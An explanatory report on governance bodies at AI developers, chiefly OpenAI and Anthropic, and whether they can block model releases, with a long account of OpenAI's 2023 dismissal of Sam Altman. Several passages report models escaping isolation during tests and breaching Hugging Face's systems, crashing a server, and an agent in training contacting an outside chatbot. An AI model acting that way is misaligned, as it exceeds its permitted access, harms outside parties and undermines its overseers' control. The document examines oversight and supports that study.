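# Which oversight bodies at AI developers can block a model release, and how that power has held up

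## What it means to block a model release

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have set up bodies to restrain them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a safety committee. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a trust that chooses most of its directors. Some developers also have panels of outside advisers. Whether any of these bodies could stop management from releasing a particular model depends on legal details that vary widely among them.

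Releasing a model, which developers also call external deployment, means making it available to customers or to the public. A release can happen in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with access approved customer by customer. Blocking a release therefore includes delaying or limiting it, as well as banning it outright.

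A blocking power is any power to stop or delay a release against management's wishes. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company's decision to hold back its own model is not evidence that an overseer could have forced it to.

### From test to launch

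OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models and deciding what safeguards a release needs. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. OpenAI has two frameworks, and it wrote one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The other, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks and is the better guide to how a launch happens. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to revise the *Preparedness Framework* by August 2026, so its details may change.

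Under the 2025 version, staff first run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. They use a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what the model can do for a determined attacker. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a route to such harm that has no precedent. Human experts can investigate further where the automated scores leave doubt. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would also evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and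 the alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended).

The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards, which lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

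The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Management appoints the advisory group's members and can act without consulting them. The framework explicitly denies the group any ability to "filibuster".

The board of directors sits above management. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the process doesn't require a launch to wait for the board, so if the directors do nothing, the model ships.

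### Directors, shares and public purposes

A company's shareholders normally elect a board of directors, which has ultimate authority over the business. The board hires and fires the chief executive but leaves most daily decisions to management. At most companies, these decisions include product launches.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to take proper care and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, this roughly means serving the shareholders over time, so a director who wants to block a lucrative product should be able to explain how blocking it helps shareholders. But courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed decision, so directors usually have more room to be cautious than the phrase "duty to shareholders" suggests.

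Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business, OpenAI Group PBC, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must consider more than shareholders' interests. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Anthropic must balance the interests of its shareholders, the interests of people its activities affect, and its stated public mission. This duty gives directors a stronger justification for refusing a profitable but dangerous release, but it does not oblige them to refuse, because a board can also fulfill it by weighing the same interests and deciding to release the model.

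A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn money and own a business, but it must spend what it earns on its stated purpose, and its directors have a duty to serve that purpose.

A company can also issue several classes of shares with different rights, so a shareholder's control need not match its share of the equity. One class might carry ten votes a share and another none, while a third has the sole right to elect certain directors. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity in OpenAI's business, Stokel-Walker reports, yet it can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. The documents that set out a body's rights are therefore a much better guide to its power than its financial stake.

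### Five kinds of power and a launch on Friday

Those rights come in five kinds: deciding, dismissing, approving, appointing and advising. An invented case brings out how far apart they are.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three days and has promised customers that date. Tests suggest that the model could help a novice produce a known pathogen, and the safeguards meant to prevent this have failed several times. Management has seen the results and thinks the remaining risk is acceptable, but one overseer who has read the same results thinks the model is unsafe.

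An overseer with the power to decide can block a release immediately, because it either makes the release decision itself or can replace someone else's decision with its own. In practice, the chief executive usually has this power. A board that can reverse the chief executive's decision has it indirectly, and would need to meet and vote before the scheduled release.

An overseer who sits on the board could call an emergency meeting for Wednesday and win a vote to dismiss the chief executive, but a launch planned for Friday would still go ahead unless the replacement cancelled it. Dismissal would also throw the whole company into turmoil to delay one product, which is out of proportion to the goal. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later. The threat of dismissal may well restrain a chief executive over the years, but it is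 hard to believe that a board would carry it out over a single launch.

An approval right is much better suited to blocking a release. The company may not act without the overseer's consent, so the overseer can block an action simply by withholding consent, and management has to persuade it to agree. Anthropic's rules include a narrow approval right. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which describes a version that Anthropic has since revised, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve when the company's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

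A right to halt is also a power to block a release, but the launch goes ahead by default unless the body steps in. OpenAI's SSC has a right of this type. In the invented case, the overseer would have to learn of the problem, reach a decision and issue the order by Friday. A late order might still help if customers reach the model through the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off again. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have a copy, and a halt on Monday would achieve very little.

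Appointing, the power to elect and remove company directors, affects a release only indirectly. Even if the rules let the overseer replace directors overnight, stopping a Friday launch would require finding people willing to join the board on Thursday and overrule the chief executive about a model they had never seen. Realistically, the overseer could only phone the current directors, who may listen because they know who put them there. A deadline this short is a harsh test of the power, though launches do tend to have set dates. Over several years, appointing directors could matter more than a veto, because whoever picks the board influences who runs the company.

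An overseer with only advisory power can write a memo, ask for a meeting, and perhaps resign in protest, but management can ignore the advice and release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal body with a fixed place in the release process, which makes it harder to overlook than a panel of outsiders, but its power is also only advisory.

### Five questions to ask of any power

Stokel-Walker points out that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it. Even an approval right can turn out to be ineffective. Five questions help determine whether it is.

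1. Does the written power cover this decision? A right to block new models may not extend to an upgrade of an old one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, applies to incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group settles the doubtful cases. If Friday's launch counted as a routine update, the overseer might have no standing to object.

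2. Does the body learn of the problem in time? The overseer in the example had the test results on Tuesday. Most overseers rely on management to send them such things. OpenAI's SSC can demand reports, but its members have to know that there is something to ask about.

3. Can anyone override it? An override is a lawful way to set aside a body's decision, or to change or abolish the body. Management's freedom to act without the Safety Advisory Group is a plain example. Rewriting the rules is a quieter route. Safety frameworks change often: Anthropic brought three new versions of its policy into force between late April and early July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but it means that a safeguard is only as durable as the procedure for amending it.

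4. Can the people it checks replace its members? Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one year, and management decides whether to reappoint them. Someone who fought the chief executive over Friday's launch would need the chief executive's goodwill, or that of a delegate, to keep the seat.

5. Can anyone enforce its decision? Suppose the overseer refuses consent and management ships anyway. Somebody then needs both the legal standing to go to court and the will to do it. A voluntary policy generally gives outsiders no such standing. A promise made to a public authority is stronger, and the SSC's right to halt a release appears in a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general.

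One bad answer can be enough to make the power to block a release ineffective, even if the other four answers are good. For example, an overseer whose veto cannot be overridden still can't block a release if they learn about it from the newspapers after launch.

### Training and internal use

If an overseer vetoes a release and the veto holds, the model does not ship, but the company's engineers may go on using it to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. Such use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before a release or without one, is called internal deployment.

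Internal use is a large part of what AI developers do with their best models. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), in August 2026 Anthropic was heavily using a model internally that was known only as Model 2 and was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Researchers were using it to write software and automate engineering work.

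Models can also do damage before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal tests, the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. A veto over releases would not have prevented this, because nobody had proposed a release.

The written rules only partly cover models that have not been released. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further by covering significant AI agents that only staff use, if they represent a substantial advance. It also requires protection against misbehaving models before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cyberattacks. For models at the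 Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. That requirement applied to no model until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first to reach Critical, for its cyber abilities.

Developers have started to put separate checks on the stages before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. OpenAI has also interrupted training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reports that the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier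 AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of that kind.

An overseer with power over releases gains nothing from these checks unless its written rights also cover them. A release has a date, so a body can require its consent before then. But training goes on for weeks or months, and staff can start using a new model gradually, so the rules also have to specify when somebody must stop and ask for consent.

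## Who decides when no outside body steps in

At every leading AI developer, executives ordinarily decide whether to release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published safety frameworks, but the people who approve releases under them work for the company that wants to sell the model. The frameworks differ mainly in how many people must approve a release and who is told afterwards.

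### OpenAI's advisers and the person they advise

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive, or a delegate, decides, but the group has some influence before that point. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it approves the threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm) and judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it can seek an outside expert's opinion. A finding that a model has reached the High level can delay its release.

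Management controls who sits on the group, including the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who wanted more lenient recommendations could get them by choosing whom to appoint, without overruling anyone.

If an OpenAI executive released a model against the group's advice, colleagues would probably find out. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major launches.

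The group also depends on the staff who run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, management decides how to organise this work, so the people who produce the evidence for a launch ultimately report to the person who decides on it.

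As with launches, the chief executive decides whether to amend the *Preparedness Framework*, after the advisory group reviews the proposed changes and makes a recommendation.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI gave Astra the rating without having made the update, while planning to release the model "soon". OpenAI did list protections for Astra, such as isolated test environments and stronger security for the weights, and it had announced in August that it would revise the framework. Those protections may well be adequate, but a requirement to halt until standards exist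 has little force if the company can set the standards as it goes.

### Two frameworks, one decision-maker

OpenAI published its other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, and said then that the *Preparedness Framework* was still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The two frameworks differ a good deal in scope.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
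|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models | Every frontier model bound for release, and major agents that only staff use | Models released outside the company, and some internal ones where the risk is evasion of oversight |
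| Main stopping rule | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI may seek it |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down", which is only partly fair. The newer framework covers much smaller disasters, as well as manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the older one. The two also differ less on outside testing than the critics suggest, because the older one committed OpenAI to outside tests only if it thought them worthwhile. The critics' best point is that the newer framework lacks the older one's duty to stop development. However, California law penalises breaches of the newer framework, so the older framework's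 stricter rule has less legal backing.

The two frameworks agree on who decides. In the newer one, OpenAI refers readers to the older one's decision-making appendix for details of how it governs launches. The newer framework adds one body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union. This board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and OpenAI will present important changes to the framework to both the board and the SSC. But the framework describes the board's role as oversight and gives it no stated right to refuse a launch.

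### The reviews OpenAI added in November 2026

OpenAI's models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's 18 November announcement. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

The first move gives a frontier model much more access. During research, the model runs in an isolated environment. Once staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public.

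Before a release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and uses automated attacks to probe the model for weaknesses. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitoring produced during internal use. This review is a good idea because weeks of real work can reveal behaviour that a test suite misses, and OpenAI can see it before customers use the model.

The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. OpenAI has therefore added points at which someone must make a case for continuing, but as far as it has described them, management still makes the decisions. The advisory group cannot decide whether a model is released, but it does have a say over the disclosure of safety incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if people disagree about whether to publish, the group has the final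 word.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the agreement of both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

The process centres on a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. Specialists inside the company draft it, ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak reasoning, and usually seek comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can proceed. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only after they have decided.

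Sending overseers the criticism along with the conclusion is valuable, since overseers elsewhere might see only the conclusion. But these overseers receive the criticism after the decision has been made, so they would have to reverse the decision instead of withholding consent. Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

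The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, so the officer can presumably veto them within management. However, the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not protect the officer from being replaced. An officer who refused approval would probably be relying on the embarrassment of a public dismissal to deter the company from dismissing them.

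The exception is narrow. The board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report, not the launch itself, when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic lets the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret the policy, which seems to include deciding what counts as major. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and says they will not accompany each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the board or the LTBT to vote on that analysis.

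OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but the framework doesn't require anyone outside management to agree that the company has met them. An executive who wants to launch has an incentive to argue that competitors are worse, so it makes sense to require a second opinion at that point, as Anthropic's rule does despite its gaps.

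### Who else Anthropic informs

According to Anthropic, a revision in April 2026 allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and required the company to brief the trust regularly. Without such a request, Anthropic must commission a full review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need.

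Reviewers may publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer will normally have decided, so a critical review is more likely to affect the next model than the current one. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

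At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. The board receives quarterly updates on these complaints, and at least one director must be able to receive complaints about the officer. These measures don't stop a launch, but they make it harder for two executives to hide a bad one.

Anthropic's policy is harder to change than OpenAI's. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite was still a large retreat, because it dropped that unconditional promise.

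Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In other circumstances, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic's argument is serious, but the change replaces a rule that outsiders could check with executives' judgement about their rivals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

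### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that the other four developers published in 2025 also left the decision to management. None gave a body independent of the company's executives the right to block a release.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came closest to deciding by committee. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 provided for corporate governance bodies to review and approve the response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. The bodies it named included Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. A committee of senior colleagues can refuse approval and may be harder to pressure than one officer, but its members have the same employer as the team that built the model.

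Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name) was the most explicit about who decides. Staff submit an assessment and a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* relied on review by senior company decision-makers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its *Risk Management Framework* to make designated staff responsible for particular risks.

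A board of directors could in principle overrule any of these people, but its power to do so depends on who elects it. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board, and he holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If directors blocked a model he wanted to release, he could vote them out at the next election. Musk is in a similar position, since SpaceX, which he runs and controls, acquired xAI in February 2026. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes, but neither is chief executive, so the board can overrule the chief executive as long as the founders don't object. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and its board has the usual leverage over the chief executive.

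Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose three of the seven directors. The trust chooses the other four.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

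This is real evidence of restraint. Holding back products costs money, and Anthropic did so only eleven days after its shares began trading, a difficult time to tell investors about a delay. The pause also counts against the cynical view that safety frameworks never make executives give up anything that matters. The founders' voting control may even have helped, because shareholders who dislike the pause cannot vote Amodei out, but it would also protect a chief executive who decided to rush a release.

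The pause provides almost no evidence about oversight, though, because management itself wanted to stop. The board or the trust might have insisted on a pause if Amodei had wanted to continue, and the thought of them may have influenced him, but outsiders can't tell. Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit and end a voluntary pause without an overseer's consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether the filters have improved enough.

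The same goes for OpenAI's interruptions of training in 2026. A company will look well governed for as long as its executives are cautious.

### Whether executives should have the last word

The obvious argument for leaving the decision with executives is that they know the most about the model. Their staff run the tests, and a part-time director who reads a summary once a month is poorly placed to second-guess them. Executives can also act on what they learn. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and someone who controls the budget has to approve that.

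People close to the evidence can still misread it. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, responders at OpenAI had traced suspicious activity to the evaluation responsible. According to Not For Private Gain, they advised on 27 June that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server a week later, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. People who see small anomalies every day get used to them. An outsider with less knowledge might have asked why the tests were still running. Executives' knowledge is mostly a reason to have them prepare the decision. They can explain what they know to somebody else who must agree, as Anthropic's rule on marginal risk already expects them to.

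Speed is a stronger argument, but it supports letting executives stop work quickly, not letting them launch a model alone. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. No board could have met in that time. Launching a model, however, is rarely an emergency, and a company that spent months training it can usually wait a few days for a second signature.

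Delaying a release also does harm, as executives would point out. A competitor with weaker safeguards may take the lead, and customers who need the model to defend their own systems go without it. This harm grows with the length of the delay, so it is a better argument for making the overseer decide quickly than for having no overseer. Setting a deadline for the decision would deal with much of the problem.

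Another argument for letting one named executive decide is that everybody knows whom to blame, whereas a committee can spread responsibility until nobody feels it. This is a fair point against badly designed committees. But the executive's rewards tend to depend on growth, while most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on people outside the company, and blaming the executive after a catastrophe would do little to help them. Accountability also depends on who can act on the blame, and at Meta, Zuckerberg elects the board that could dismiss him.

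## Dismissing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

A board can dismiss the executives who make the final decisions on releases. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. By 22 November, Altman was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, not to block a release, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how a release veto would hold up. This section covers it in detail because no other overseer of a leading AI developer is known to have gone so far against management, and because many of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

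### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit's board controlled this company and that the company's main fiduciary duty was to the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that priority.

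The business later became a limited liability company, but its mission still took priority. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had used the company's operating agreement to create a contractual duty to put the mission above everything else. The directors therefore owed investors no duty to maximise profit. Investors had agreed in writing that the directors might sacrifice returns, so an investor who complained that they had done so would have had a weak case.

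The board's formal position was about as strong as an overseer's can be. Investors could not vote out the nonprofit's directors, and Microsoft, which put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, had no seat on the board.

Dismissing a chief executive was also a normal use of that position. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

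The board had six members that November. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

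Altman had only recently lost a dependable majority on the board. In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testifies that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible. Then several directors left in quick succession, for various reasons, and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". So for most of that year the board could not in practice use its strongest power, although the legal documents had not changed.

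### The case against Altman

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever sent the three independent directors secret memos about Altman and Brockman. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) describes weeks of secret discussions between Sutskever and the directors about whether the two men were fit to run the company. The memo on Altman was 52 pages long. On the first page, Sutskever alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" and wrote that Altman undermined his executives and set them against one another.

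Sutskever testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He used a form of email that disappears after reading. He did not tell Altman about the discussions because he expected him to "find a way to make them disappear". He thought Altman should be fired.

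He had checked very little of it. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about a series of people named in the memo, and he had not spoken to them about the events in question. When asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He also did not remember discussing with other directors whether to interview them. Secrecy explains part of this, since every interview would have risked warning Altman. But the directors were left with a case that relied heavily on one executive, and they needed that executive to stand by it in public.

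### 16 to 22 November

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed the document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday. OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. The board anticipated "a seamless transition". It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an executive, but he quit in protest.

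McCauley later testified that over the weekend the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over, and held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

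By Sunday Murati, the interim chief executive, was trying to rehire Altman, and the directors were wavering. Altman texted Murati to ask why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But that night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They said dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission".

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman in a new subsidiary. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to quit and join the subsidiary unless the entire board resigned. Murati signed first. On Monday 20 November she told a Microsoft executive that Sutskever had also signed. Fortune (2023) reports that Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

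Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Investors were unlikely to pay that price if the staff were leaving. The sale went ahead, and OpenAI later gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part.

The directors gave way on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman's return was public by Wednesday. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not at first regain their board seats. OpenAI (2023) announced in December that Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

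### Why a lawful dismissal did not last

According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required his removal. The directors reversed the decision themselves because they could not run OpenAI without its employees. No court or shareholder vote overturned it.

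The directors could remove Altman as chief executive, but they had no way to keep the staff. They also had little hold over Microsoft, which supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on. Microsoft had no vote on the dismissal, but it could offer all the staff jobs. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that Nadella described Microsoft during the crisis as "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

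That offer also undermined the directors' most drastic argument. Sutskever testified that when the executives said destroying the company would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Toner had a point in principle, since a charity set up to make AGI safe and beneficial need not keep its business alive in all circumstances. But the staff were threatening to keep building AGI at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them.

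Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in the later lawsuit that she had signed a letter calling for Altman's return because she thought OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. She thought its people would then end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The 750 signatures therefore did not all express confidence in Altman, but they had the same effect on the board as if they had.

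It is harder to say whether a better-run dismissal would have held. WilmerHale criticised the directors for moving too fast, without notifying important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

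Toner's answer is that Murati could have supplied one. Toner testified that Murati's complaints had been a significant factor in the decision, yet Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team so. According to Field, Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her own support could decide it. Murati's position was that she had criticised Altman's management but still wanted him to remain chief executive, and those views are compatible. The directors should have found out before Friday whether their chosen successor supported the dismissal.

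A commentary in Fortune (2023), published the day after the board gave in, offered a simpler explanation: "Looks like the money won." Better preparation would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's offer. Altman organised well enough without advance notice, and notice would have given him more time. Even so, what the board lacked most was probably a successor who would defend the decision with evidence. Such a successor might have split the staff, and a split staff would have been much less frightening to the board than a united one.

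The nonprofit's new directors had the same legal powers as the old ones, but they knew that most of the directors who had used those powers to dismiss the chief executive had lost their seats. Some critics concluded that the nonprofit no longer controlled anything, which somewhat overstates the change. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit had come under the effective control of its own business.

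A refusal to release a model might not have collapsed in the same way. Altman would have kept his job, and employees would have had much less reason to leave over a postponed product than over the loss of a popular chief executive. But the board would still have needed the support of its staff and its main investor to block a lucrative launch. The crisis shows that this board could lose a dispute with them, but it doesn't show that blocking a release would have caused one.

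### What the directors were worried about

The board said publicly that it had dismissed Altman for not being candid, and on the Sunday it added that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It didn't mention a dangerous model, but many people suspected there was one, partly because the board's statement was so vague.

WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. They found that the November statement accurately described the board's reasons. They concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

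This finding warrants caution. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the settlement that reinstated Altman, so a quiet ending suited them. OpenAI published only a summary, and Zilis testified that her greatest worry was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. But a whitewash would probably have been harder on the old board, whereas Taylor told journalists that the previous directors had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed (OODA Loop, 2024).

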